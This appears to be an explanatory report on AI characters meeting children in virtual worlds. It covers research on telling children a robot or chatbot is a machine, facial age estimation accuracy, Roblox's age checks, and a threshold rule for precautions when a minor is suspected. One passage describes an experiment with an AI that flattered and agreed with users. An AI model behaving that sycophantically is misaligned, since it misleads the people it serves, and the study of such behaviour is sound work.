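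The trust questions asked whether Nao was honest and trustworthy and could keep a secret. Trust fell by 0.44 points but stayed high. It also varied much more among the children who heard the explanations, so some may have lost a good deal of trust and others none. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have believed less in the robot's good intentions, or may have felt that Nao had kept quiet about something the experimenter had to reveal. If the second reading is right, Mia might trust Robin less after hearing the truth from her brother than after hearing it from Robin.

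Closeness, measured with statements such as "Nao is a friend", didn't differ reliably between the groups. The researchers point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions. Still, the experiment was too small to show that closeness stayed the same. The published averages and their spread are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a drop of nearly 0.4 points, almost as large as the drop in trust.

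The experiment measured what children believed about Nao's mind and how they felt towards the robot. It didn't give them a correct belief about who controlled Nao, because a research assistant was secretly operating it and most of the children hadn't noticed.

### A visible operator and a robot that explains itself

In the group's next experiment, *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met Nao once. Some could see that a person was operating it, while for others the operator was hidden. Children who knew about the operator thought Nao less autonomous and less humanlike, but there was no detectable difference in how close they felt to it, how much they trusted it or how alive they thought it was. The researchers also varied whether Nao talked about itself. When it did, children saw it as less similar to themselves, but again there was no detectable change in closeness or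 trust.

In both of these experiments, the robot never explained its own limits. In *Transparent robots* (2023), by van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or left this out. This time, the children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. A statistical analysis linked both differences to children anthropomorphising the robot less. Seeing the robot as less similar to themselves also helped explain the lower closeness, but not the lower trust. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the differences themselves, because the researchers controlled what the robot said but only measured what children thought of it.

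It is surprising that closeness fell when the robot did the explaining, given the 2020 design. Van Straten and colleagues had an adult give the explanations in that experiment, partly because they expected children to find her more credible than the robot. They also worried that a robot describing its own limits would seem to know itself, which suggests a mind. The change of speaker may explain the different result, but the later experiment also had nearly twice as many children, so it could detect a smaller change. Neither experiment compared the two speakers directly. The 2023 result is more useful for a virtual world, since Mia has no experimenter sitting beside her.

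Robin would have a harder job than Nao, though. In the 2020 experiment, Nao asked which of two foods the child preferred, and the experimenter suggested answering "pizza". Nao had only sentences about fries and pancakes, so it couldn't respond properly, and the child saw the limit for herself. Robin could discuss pizza, so Mia would have to take its word for its limits, even though its behaviour would suggest that it had very few. The experimenter also explained that robots can only say what somebody put into their computer beforehand, which would be false for a character that runs on a language model.

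### "It's a machine" and "it can't feel"

Studies before 2020 found that explaining a robot to children changed very little. In studies that van Straten and colleagues describe, children still felt companionship with a robot after hearing how it worked and controlling it themselves. Other children watched a robot being programmed and still credited it with feelings and free will. A third team introduced a robot to some children as a machine and to others as a friend. Both groups gave similar answers about its mind, but they differed slightly in where they looked.

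Van Straten and colleagues think these explanations failed because they covered the robot's motors and programs rather than whether it has a mind. A child can accept that people built a robot and still believe that it has a mind, but telling her that it can't be happy or sad contradicts that belief. The older studies also used yes/no questions, open interviews or group discussions, which may have missed changes that a five-point scale can detect.

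If the first explanation is right, the letters "AI" above Robin's head could correct Mia's belief about who controls Robin without changing what she thinks Robin feels. The Scottish schoolchildren's answers about smart speakers fit this explanation. Most chose "artificial intelligence", but many still thought the device might have feelings. Other facts may matter more to a child than who controls a character or what it feels. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier work on voice assistants in which children's trust shifted most when they learned where the assistant got its information.

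### When the manner outweighs the words

Robin could tell Mia that it is a computer and still spend the afternoon saying that it missed her. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much a chatbot's manner matters. The study recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 online and had them read two short chatbot conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The children did not chat with either chatbot themselves.

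In the relational version, the chatbot said "I care", promised to be there at any time and told the student it was proud of them. In the transparent version, it pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talked about what many students feel and what research shows. Both encouraged the student to speak to the group again. The children's average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
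|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

The children knew that both speakers were chatbots but still rated the relational one 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, so knowing what it was did not cancel the effect of its manner. Similarly, with Nao, the explanations greatly reduced how much of a mind children saw in the robot but hardly changed their sense of being with a person.

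Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the gap in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant in their adjusted analysis. That conclusion is doubtful, because the gap is larger than the one for trust, which they treat as real, and with this many children it would be well beyond chance in a simple comparison of the two averages. The transparent chatbot probably did seem somewhat less helpful, even though its advice was much the same.

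The transparent chatbot's colder tone may have been the reason. It differed from the relational chatbot in more than its statement about feelings, and the experiment did not include a chatbot that was both warm and open about being a machine, so the results can't show how much of each gap came from the disclosure. A character that says "I'm a computer" and then cheerfully asks about the roof might lose less closeness than the transparent chatbot did, or hardly any.

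Among the children who expressed a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one, and 19% liked both equally. When parents chose for their child, they were about twice as likely to pick the transparent one (29%), but 53% still picked the relational one. Some parents thought the relational chatbot would suit a child who was lonely or afraid of being judged.

Children who preferred the relational chatbot also scored higher on average for stress (by about 4 points) and anxiety (by about 6) than those who preferred the transparent one, on scales where 10 points is one standard deviation. Their parents rated their family relationships about 5 points lower. Their friendships were also weaker, but the difference was clear only in comparison with children who liked both chatbots equally. Preference was not reliably linked to depression, and differences in loneliness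 were too small to be sure of.

These links are modest. A child's preference accounted for about 3% to 5% of the variation in stress, anxiety and relationships, and only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot. The study also can't show whether stress makes a warm chatbot more attractive or whether something else explains both. But if the pattern holds in virtual worlds, many of the children who most want a character to sound as if it cares will have less support elsewhere.

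### From knowing to being safer

Disclosure may not protect a child, because each step in the usual argument for it can fail. The argument is that a child who knows a character is AI will expect less of it, and so will become less attached and more careful.

Teenagers' own accounts suggest that knowing a character is AI may not prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting social relationships. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief over a companion they knew was artificial. The paper traces the feeling of a two-way relationship to three things a companion offers: replies that fit what the user has just said, a shared history, and a recognisable personality. A user can enjoy all three while knowing that the companion is artificial.

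A language model picked out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, but nobody confirmed the writers' ages. The researchers also searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse. The posts therefore show that people can stay attached to a character they know is AI, but not how often this happens.

Learning that a character is a machine may even make a child less guarded. In a study in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), children aged 8 to 12 had a half-hour interview about bullying with either a person or a humanoid robot. Of those who talked to the robot, 49% said things like the interviewer wouldn't judge them or pass on what they said, compared with 19% of those who talked to a person. One child said of the robot, "if I had a Hannah in my room I would tell her everything".

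The two studies made different comparisons, so this result need not contradict the Dutch finding that explanations lower trust. Van Straten's children all knew they were with a robot, and only some were told about its limits. The bullying study compared a robot with a human. Mia's case is closer to the bullying study, because she thinks Robin is another child until she is told it is a machine. She might then think less of Robin's understanding but feel safer telling it a secret. The bullying figures support only the first of these effects, because they count what children said about the interviewer, not how much they revealed about being bullied.

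Confiding isn't necessarily bad, and a bullied child may need to tell somebody. The danger is that Mia may take "I'm a computer" to mean "nobody else will know", which is false if staff can read the conversation. If they can, Robin should tell her that too.

A label that lowers people's trust in an AI may still not change what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. They saw either no label, a plain notice that it was AI, a warning about flattery, or a warning about flattery and its effects. The plain notice made no detectable difference to how people saw the AI. Both warnings about flattery reduced their trust in its morals by slightly under a fifth of a standard deviation and made them a little less likely to want to use it again, but neither did much to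 reduce the influence of its advice.

This is the only experiment described here that measured both people's opinion of an AI and its influence on them, and the two did not change together. It doesn't settle the matter for Mia, because the plain notice probably told most participants something they already knew, whereas it would be news to her. A child who learns that Robin isn't a nine-year-old has a new reason not to arrange to meet it, whatever happens to her trust. That benefit comes from the correct belief alone, and none of the robot or chatbot experiments tested it.

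### Reminders that children stop noticing

If one disclosure does little, a platform could repeat it. New York, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. But repetition can lead to habituation, where people respond less to something the more often they see it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how AI disclaimers often appear in the same form whatever the topic or risk, and how users can come to treat them as background text.

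The same paper also raises the possibility that users will take a statement such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Mia might likewise think that Robin must be truthful because it admitted to being a computer. In contrast, the children in *Transparent robots* trusted the robot less after it described its limits, but they met it only once and hadn't spent months hearing the same admission.

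The closest thing to repeated reminders for children is the first Nao experiment, in which an adult interrupted 14 times, about once every 50 seconds. Each time, the adult told the child aloud something different about what Nao had just said or done. A banner that shows Mia the same sentence every afternoon has none of these advantages. The experiment measured the effect within minutes, so it doesn't show how long such explanations would keep working.

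Some researchers think repeated reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know that they aren't talking to a person. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or tell the whole school. Since confiding strengthens attachment, a reminder could increase the dependence it was supposed to prevent.

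This argument is weaker than it looks. If reminders fail because they tell people nothing new, they can't also encourage confiding by informing people that the listener is a machine. They would have to work by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. Laestadius also says that current evidence doesn't support the idea that reminders reduce attachment. *Transparent robots* provides some evidence that a disclosure can reduce attachment in children meeting a robot for the first time. It doesn't show whether a disclosure would loosen an attachment that had already formed, and Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that researchers still need to work out the best wording and timing.

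### When the truth might hurt

The same two researchers also worry that somebody who feels alone may feel more so on hearing that their only listener isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, they warn, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in users who want to join the chatbot in its own reality. The researchers have no trial showing that reminders cause this, but the possible harm is serious enough to count against sending blunt notices to a child in distress.

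They are concerned with people who knowingly choose a chatbot. Mia doesn't know that Robin is a computer, so not telling her would leave her deceived, and she may well find out anyway. She might be disappointed if she learns on the first afternoon, but after six months of calling Robin her best friend, she might feel foolish or betrayed. The risk of hurting her is therefore a reason to tell her early.

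A more basic objection is that the illusion itself may do some good. Van Straten and colleagues cite Collins, who thinks critics use words like "deception" and "vulnerability" too loosely and should consider what people might gain from believing that a robot is alive. For instance, a robot could keep a hospitalized child company when no person can be there, and explaining its limits might spoil that.

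Van Straten's doctoral thesis, *The next best friend* (2021), found that transparency can change children's relationships with robots without preventing them. In a University of Amsterdam announcement of the thesis, she said that children may see a robot as a potential friend even when they know its limits, so it may be possible to gain the benefits without deceiving them. This is a good reply to Collins, but it weakens the case for disclosure as a protection from attachment. The more of the friendship that survives disclosure, the less the child loses, but the less she is protected from becoming dependent. The later finding that closeness fell when the robot described itself suggests that disclosure somewhat reduces the benefit for a child who gains from the friendship and somewhat protects one who is too attached.

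Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in conversations that aren't emotionally intense. If they are right, Robin would do better to tell Mia that it is an AI while they are choosing planks for the treehouse than to wait until she is crying about school.

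## How a platform or character can estimate that a user is a minor

Robin needs some idea of Mia's age to choose between an answer for a five-year-old and one for a twelve-year-old. The age on the account, the user's real age and the character's estimate can all differ. Mia is nine, but her account lists her brother's age, nineteen, and Robin might guess seven or eight from her high voice and a story about a lost tooth.

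Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Age estimation is the kind that infers age from a face, voice, movement or behaviour, so it always has some error.

### What each method measures

| Method | What it establishes | Data it needs | Likely result for Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What somebody typed | A date of birth | Nineteen |
| Identity document | The age of the person named on it | The document, often with a selfie to match | Nineteen, if her brother showed his |
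| Parental confirmation | What an adult says about a child | Contact details and some evidence that the adult is the parent | None, because nobody asks on an adult's account |
| Facial age estimation | How old a face looks | A photo or short video | Depends on which of them faced the camera |
| Voice | How old a speaker sounds | Recorded or live speech | Probably a child |
| Conversation | What age the words suggest | A transcript | Probably a child |
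| Behaviour | Whether habits resemble those of known children | Records of play, contacts and hours | Perhaps a change of player |
| Headset movement | Body size and way of moving | Positions of the head and hands | Probably a child, if she is standing |

The last four results are judgements about what such methods could show, not test results.

Self-declaration is the cheapest method and the most prone to error. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining facial age estimation* that regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States have ruled it insufficient. It is still common on services that offer only AI characters. eSafety (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, found that four AI companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub) had no robust age verification and that children could reach adult features. These are chatbot services rather than virtual worlds, but children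 encounter the same kind of character on them.

An identity document gives a reliable date of birth, but only for the person named on it. Similarly, credit card and mobile phone checks show only that an adult holds the card or phone contract. Parental confirmation works only if the adult is the child's parent and knows who uses the account.

All of these usually happen once, and the result stays with the account. Voice, conversation, behaviour and movement can be observed for as long as somebody plays, so they could reveal that Mia has taken over from her brother.

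### From a face to a decision

Facial age estimation has the best public test results. Rijo describes four steps. Software finds the face in the picture, then checks that it belongs to a live person and isn't a photograph. A neural network trained on faces of known age then estimates the person's age, and a rule turns that estimate into a decision.

Rules for accepting an age estimate usually include a safety margin. If the legal limit is 18, a service might accept only people whose estimated age is at least 25 and send everyone else to another check, such as a document check. The higher figure is called the challenge age.

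The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these systems on about eleven million official photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report the results, and an update of August 2025 covers 33 algorithms. They use three measures that are easy to confuse:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average gap in years between estimated and true age. If the software takes three 17-year-olds for 15, 18 and 20, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 years, and the mean is 2. It doesn't matter whether the guess was too high or too low.
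- **The false positive rate** is the share of people under the limit who pass. These are the missed minors.
- **The false negative rate** is the share of people over the limit who fail. These are adults treated as minors, at least until they pass another check.

The table gives results for five of the algorithms on photographs from US immigration offices, with a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25. If a developer entered several versions, the table shows the latest. The adults are aged 18 to 71, and each year of age counts equally.

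| Developer | Mean error at 18–24, in years | 14-year-olds missed | 17-year-olds missed | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Innovatrics | 2.3 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| ROC | 3.2 | 0.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Yoti | 3.3 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Neurotechnology | 3.2 | 5.8% | 16.9% | 14.0% |

ROC's and Neurotechnology's algorithms have the same mean error, but Neurotechnology's missed about two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. A platform that compared only mean errors would rate them equally.

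Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that mean errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest entries in May 2026. It gives the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Several algorithms had overall rates below 1% in the August 2025 tables, but the higher figure probably comes from a different calculation, not from worse technology. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, adds that rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the threshold.

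### Why the limit is the hard part

An age estimate that is off by three years can class a 17-year-old as an adult, but the same error makes no difference for a 40-year-old. Most mistakes happen near the age limit, where a small error is enough to cross it. Regula's algorithm classified one in a thousand 14-year-olds as 25 or over, compared with 24 in a thousand 17-year-olds.

Because of the safety margin, many young adults fail the check. The same algorithm accepted only 7.6% of 19-year-olds, so Mia's brother would have had about a 92% chance of having to prove his age in some other way. The 12.6% in the table is much lower because it includes people in their fifties and sixties, who pass easily.

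A seven-year margin would be impractical for limits of 13 or 16, because a service would have to ask most teenagers for a document that many of them don't have. Hanaoka and colleagues also tested children's visa photographs from Mexico. Regula's mean error was 1.0 year for nine-year-olds, 1.7 for 13-year-olds and 2.2 for 16-year-olds. Its estimate was within a year of the true age for 60% of the nine-year-olds but only 29% of the 16-year-olds. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, similarly noted that far fewer methods can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell adults from under-18s.

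An algorithm that estimates adults' ages well may still do poorly on children. Youverse's algorithm had a mean error of 3.1 years for young adults in the immigration photographs and 6.1 years for nine-year-olds in the visa photographs.

Errors are most frequent near the age limit, but letting a nine-year-old into an adult space is more harmful than letting in someone who turns 18 next month. NIST's combined score for missed minors covers ages 13 to 17 and gives the younger ages less weight, partly to reflect how likely people of each age are to try to get in. That weighting makes sense for alcohol sales but is a poor fit for a virtual world where many nine-year-olds want to play.

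### Sex, birthplace and skin tone

In the immigration photographs, 30 of the 33 algorithms mistook girls aged 14 to 17 for people aged 25 or over more often than they did boys of the same age. Yoti's latest version made this error for 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

Differences by place of birth can be even larger. Innovatrics' algorithm missed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, but 22% of girls born in West Africa, 1.4% of girls born in East Asia and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The West African figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

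NIST doesn't publish error rates by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that the colour of skin in a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera. They also reject the Fitzpatrick scale, which many AI researchers use to classify skin tone, because dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Their main objection to grouping results by skin tone is that a neural network can respond to many other features, such as cheekbones, lips and eyebrows. Instead, they use region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and leave out countries with high immigration from other continents, such as the United States and France. The high error for West African girls may be related to skin tone, but these tests can't show how much.

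Picture quality also affects accuracy. NIST describes its border photographs as webcam images that often have poor lighting or a turned head. Jumio's algorithm missed 8.8% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the immigration office photographs and 42.9% in the border ones, while the rate for Idemia's first entry rose only from 1.2% to 1.5%. A selfie that a child takes in her bedroom is probably more like the border photographs.

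Age estimates can vary even for the same face. NIST ran the algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who used the same pose for years. His estimated age varied with a standard deviation of about two years even for the steadiest algorithms, and nearly all the estimates from the first six algorithms were too high. Estimates also rose and fell during a one-minute phone video of another man who sat almost still. A child close to an age limit might therefore fail a check and pass it a minute later without doing anything different.

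### Roblox puts age checks in front of chat

Roblox uses facial age estimation on a larger scale than any other service described here. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), players take a video selfie, and software from the company Persona estimates their age. Roblox says the videos are deleted afterwards. In January 2026, Roblox extended the age check for chat users from a few regions to everywhere chat is available (Roblox, *A New Era of Safety*, 2026).

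The announcement refers to chatting "with others", and it is unclear whether that includes talking to an AI character in somebody's game. If it doesn't, a child who has never had an age check could still talk to one.

Roblox uses its age estimate to place each player in an age band. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox rolls out mandatory facial age checks for in-game chat worldwide* reports that players can generally chat only within their own band or a neighbouring one. Children under nine need a parent's consent, and players aged 13 and over can add people through Trusted Connections.

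Because players can chat with those in neighbouring age bands, placing a user in the wrong band also changes which other bands they can chat with. Suppose that three of the bands cover ages 9 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 and 17. A 12-year-old in the right band can chat with players up to 15, but if the software estimates her age as 13, she can chat with players up to 17.

Mistaking an adult for a child is more worrying than the reverse on a platform that separates the two, because an adult whom the software takes for 15 ends up among children. NIST describes an adult's failed age check as an "inconvenience", which is accurate for an adult buying beer but understates the risk here. The usual safety margin would make the problem worse. If Roblox treated everybody who looked under 25 as a minor, it would miss fewer children but put many more young adults in with them. It would need a second check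 to confirm that somebody who looks young is a minor.

Roblox's system sorts users into age bands, but there is no public figure for how often it puts them in the wrong one. The Inquirer notes that some experts were cautious about the reliability of facial age estimation. Roblox told Ofcom in a reply that outside laboratories had tested and certified Persona's technology. Certification shows that the software met a standard in a laboratory, but it doesn't give an error rate for children holding phones in badly lit rooms. NIST's August 2025 tables don't help, because Persona isn't among the developers listed.

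Roblox has also begun to tie whole accounts to age, a plan that Mediaweek's *Roblox expands age checks amid child safety pressure* (2026) reported in April. According to The Nightly's *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*, Australia was among the first countries to get the new accounts for under-16s, Roblox Kids and Roblox Select, in May.

#### What the Australian regulator found

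In 2025 Roblox promised eSafety that it would turn chat off for Australian children until they had gone through age estimation, and that it would stop adults contacting under-16s without a parent's consent. The regulator then tested the platform in 2026. In August eSafety reported that:

- adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent;
- adults and children could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games;
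- anybody on Roblox could see a child's connections;
- anybody could also see a child's profile, including interests and avatar pictures, and the child had no way to hide it.

Roblox would have had these problems even if its software had judged every child's age exactly from their face, because an age check protects a child only in the features that use the result. For example, if a forum ignores age, an adult can use it to reach a child whom the chat system would have kept him away from.

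Roblox gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking, although it believes that it is meeting its legal obligations and a spokesman told The Nightly that it had delivered on the commitments it made over the previous 12 months. Sinha (2026), in *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*, says the undertaking will last three years. Roblox had three months to make the changes and must hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including its use of age estimation. The audit could supply the missing error rates if the auditor measures them and somebody publishes them.

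#### People who don't cooperate

NIST's tests leave out disguises, make-up and other attempts to fool the camera, so error rates will be higher on real services, where some users try to cheat. Australia has restricted social media accounts for under-16s, and an early evaluation by eSafety found that three months after the restriction began, most children who had accounts beforehand still had them or had opened new ones. The main reason given was that platforms had failed to put effective age assurance in place. The evaluation covered social media rather than games, and its finding doesn't separate children who got past an age check from children who never faced one.

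### One thousand adult accounts

Suppose a virtual world has 1,000 users registered as adults, 50 of whom are really minors like Mia. The platform runs a test that correctly classifies 90% of the minors and 90% of the adults.

The test flags 45 of the 50 minors, missing 5, and also flags 95 of the 950 adults. Only 45 of the 140 people flagged (32%) are minors, so a platform that treated every flag as proof of childhood would be wrong about two in three of them. For the same reason, most of the players a child suspected of being AI characters were real people.

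| Users and test | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Flags that are right | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minors, one test | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 50 minors, flagged only if two tests agree | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 730 minors, one test | 657 | 27 | 96% | 73 |

The second row gives averages and assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Requiring both tests to agree removes most of the wrong flags but nearly doubles the missed minors. In practice the gain would be smaller, because several tests tend to misjudge the same people. For example, a voice test and a test of conversation topics could both flag a primary school teacher who has a high voice and chats about her class.

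The last row uses the proportion of minors among Roblox's age-checked users (73%). At that proportion, almost every flag is correct, but 73 of the 316 users the test doesn't flag (23%) are minors. So where most users are children, a character has little reason to treat an unflagged player as an adult.

The invented test is also simpler than a real one because it is equally accurate at every age. A real test would catch nearly all the nine-year-olds and mainly miss 16- and 17-year-olds, and most of the adults it flagged would be about the age of Mia's brother.

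### What Robin could work out for itself

An AI character receives the age on a player's account only if the platform or the builder passes it on. The character could also estimate the player's age and report the estimate to the game in a structured output, such as a field called "probably under 13".

Robin could get Mia's vocabulary, bedtime and teacher from a transcript, and audio would add her voice. Children have smaller vocal tracts than adults, so their voices have higher resonances as well as a higher pitch. These differences should help distinguish a nine-year-old from most men. They help less with a 14-year-old girl and a 25-year-old woman, whose voices may be very similar, and a teenage boy whose voice has broken may sound like an adult. Voice changers and naturally high adult voices would also cause errors.

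What a user says can also mislead. "I lost a tooth this morning" is strong evidence that the user is a child, but "we have to be in bed by eight" could come from a father talking about his family, and even "I'm nine" may be part of a game. A character that waits for several different hints will mistake fewer adults for children, but it will also talk for longer to a child it hasn't recognised.

A language model will readily give a probability for such a guess. If Robin's model reports an 85% chance that Mia is under 13, that figure is meaningful only if someone has compared many of the model's estimates with players' true ages and found that about 85% of those made at that confidence level were right. The research on teenagers' Reddit posts did not include this check. Public tests like NIST's, with results broken down by age and sex, would be just as useful for guesses based on conversation.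 They would also need separate results for people with accents, people speaking a second language and people with disabilities that affect speech, because a model could mistake an adult who speaks simply for a child.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of age but may be better evidence that the player has changed. If an account usually used for fighting at midnight is used to build treehouses at four in the afternoon, someone else may be wearing the headset, or the usual player may have a day off.

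### Headsets

A VR headset covers the eyes and much of the upper face, so an ordinary face check has to happen before the headset goes on. Mia's brother could pass the check on his phone and then hand her the headset. Families often share one headset, so the age on the account is a less reliable guide to who is playing than it would be on a personal phone. A platform could ask who is playing each time the headset goes on, but it would again be relying on self-declaration.

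To animate an avatar, the headset continuously tracks the position of the player's head and hands, which a phone game doesn't do. The height of the head above the floor and the distance between the outstretched hands give a rough idea of how tall the player is. A nine-year-old is usually much shorter than a 19-year-old man. But Mia might be standing on her bed, her brother might be playing from a chair, and plenty of adults are no taller than a 12-year-old. Wheelchair users would be especially likely to be mistaken for children. NIST's figures don't apply to this method, because its tests use photographs of faces.

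Movement data could also show that a different person is playing, without an estimate of age. People differ in their size, reach and gestures, so a recording of someone's movements can identify them. A platform that had learned how Mia's brother moves could notice that somebody else was playing and ask for a new check.

The same property is a serious privacy problem. If movement can show that Mia isn't her brother, it can also help to recognise her when she plays under another name, and she can't change her body as she would a password. The platform already receives the data to draw her avatar, so she wouldn't see a camera prompt or form alerting her to the new use.

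### The privacy cost of being surer

Some age checks reveal much more than others. A passport shows a name, a photograph and an exact date of birth, when the platform may only need to know whether somebody is over 13. Facial age estimation can reveal less. As Hanaoka and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to identify the person, and the software can delete the picture as soon as it has estimated an age. But users, including Roblox's players, can't see whether the picture is deleted and have to trust the company to delete it.

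Making fewer mistakes about age usually requires collecting more information from users. When NIST raised the challenge age from 25 to 31, the combined score for missed minors with Innovatrics' algorithm fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, but the share of adults who would need another check rose from 12.1% to 27.3%. If that check required a document, a service with a million adult users would have to ask about 152,000 more of them for one, and some people have no documents to show.

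Estimating age from speech and behaviour spares people the form and the selfie, but it requires analysing every user continuously, including the adults who make up most of the users in the thousand-account example. It may also lead a character to ask a child personal questions just to improve its estimate. The platform could avoid some of this by making the estimate itself, sending Robin an age band instead of a birthday, and deleting the audio and movement data behind the estimate. An age band is enough for Robin to decide that Mia is probably too young for a joke about beer.

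## What an AI character should do when it suspects a minor

Robin will rarely be certain that a player is a child, and how strongly it needs to suspect this depends on the response. A slight suspicion is enough reason to skip a joke about beer, because an adult loses almost nothing by missing it. Messaging a player's parents requires a stronger suspicion, because if the player turns out to be 30, the platform has embarrassed a customer and told outsiders what he was doing.

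### How much suspicion a precaution needs

Let *p* be the probability that the player is a minor, and suppose Robin is considering a single precaution, such as dropping jokes about alcohol. If it takes the precaution and the player is an adult, the adult bears a cost *A*. If it doesn't and the player is a minor, the minor bears a cost *M*, the harm that the precaution would have prevented. On average:

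- taking the precaution costs (1 − *p*) × *A*;
- leaving it out costs *p* × *M*.

Taking the precaution is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*. Adding *pA* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *M*) > *A*, so Robin should take it when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

Suppose, with invented values, that a mistake does 1 unit of harm to an adult and 20 to a minor. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. It would be 50% if the harms were equal, and about 95% if the harm to the adult were 20 times the harm to the minor. The table applies the rule to six responses, also using invented values.

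| Response | Cost to an adult (*A*) | Harm prevented for a minor (*M*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer disclosure | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Dropping unsuitable topics | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Declining personal details | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| Ending the exchange | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Alerting a human moderator | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Involving a parent | 40 | 10 | 80% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 adult accounts, 32% of the players whom the age test flagged were minors, which is well above the first three thresholds and below the other three. Robin should therefore change how it talks to a flagged player, but it shouldn't walk away or call anybody because of the flag alone. Where 73% of players are minors, even a player whom the test hasn't flagged has a 23% chance of being one. That also passes the first three thresholds, so Robin might as well take those steps with everybody there.

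*M* changes with the situation. If another player is pressing Mia for her address, the harm a moderator could prevent might be 200 instead of 10, which lowers the threshold for alerting one from 50% to about 5%. Once Robin has dropped unsuitable topics and stopped asking personal questions, ending the conversation would prevent less harm. If *M* for ending it drops from 15 to 2, the threshold rises from 40% to 83%. If a response would do the child more harm than good, *M* is negative and no amount of certainty about the child's age justifies that response.

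The formula can't determine how large the harms *A* and *M* are. A company that earns its money from adults may overestimate *A*, and a frightened parent may set *M* so high that every adult has to show a passport. But using the formula at least makes them argue about the harms of a particular step, which is more useful than arguing about whether a character should "act on suspicion".

### From safe defaults to a call home

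The mildest response is to behave in a way that is safe for everyone from the start. Robin then doesn't need to estimate anyone's age, and it doesn't single out a child by treating her differently. This approach is especially useful in shared spaces, where a child may overhear even when Robin is sure it is talking to an adult. If 5% of players are minors and ten random players are within earshot, the chance that at least one is a minor is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The drawback is that adults lose horror stories and crude jokes they might enjoy, so a platform may want separate adult areas with a proper age check.

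Plainer disclosure means that Robin tells the player it is a computer before she asks. This adds one sentence that an adult doesn't need, but a child might never have thought to ask. Robin should probably say it only once, and early.

Dropping unsuitable topics has almost as little downside, but a clumsy filter could also block topics young people need to discuss, such as puberty or bullying. How a character drops a topic matters too. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 8 parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, showing them excerpts from real text chats between people aged 13 to 21 and characters on Character.ai. The interviewees disliked "hard stops", where the AI flatly refuses to go on, because these could frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. They preferred a character to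 find a reason within the story to change direction or leave.

A soft stop suits Robin, which can change the subject within the story by remarking that the roof is leaking. The risk is that a child may not realise there was a boundary. If she has suggested something dangerous, such as meeting a player she doesn't know, Robin should tell her plainly that it is a bad idea.

Declining personal details means that Robin doesn't ask for a surname, school or address and changes the subject if a player offers one. Robin can't leak details it never receives, and nobody nearby can overhear them. Declining also sets an example that may be useful, since Fiani and colleagues found in their survey of adults that children in social VR reveal personal information to adults. But a character that brushed aside everything personal would be poor company. Robin can hear about a child's dog without learning what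 street she lives on, and it must never brush aside a child who says that somebody is hurting her.

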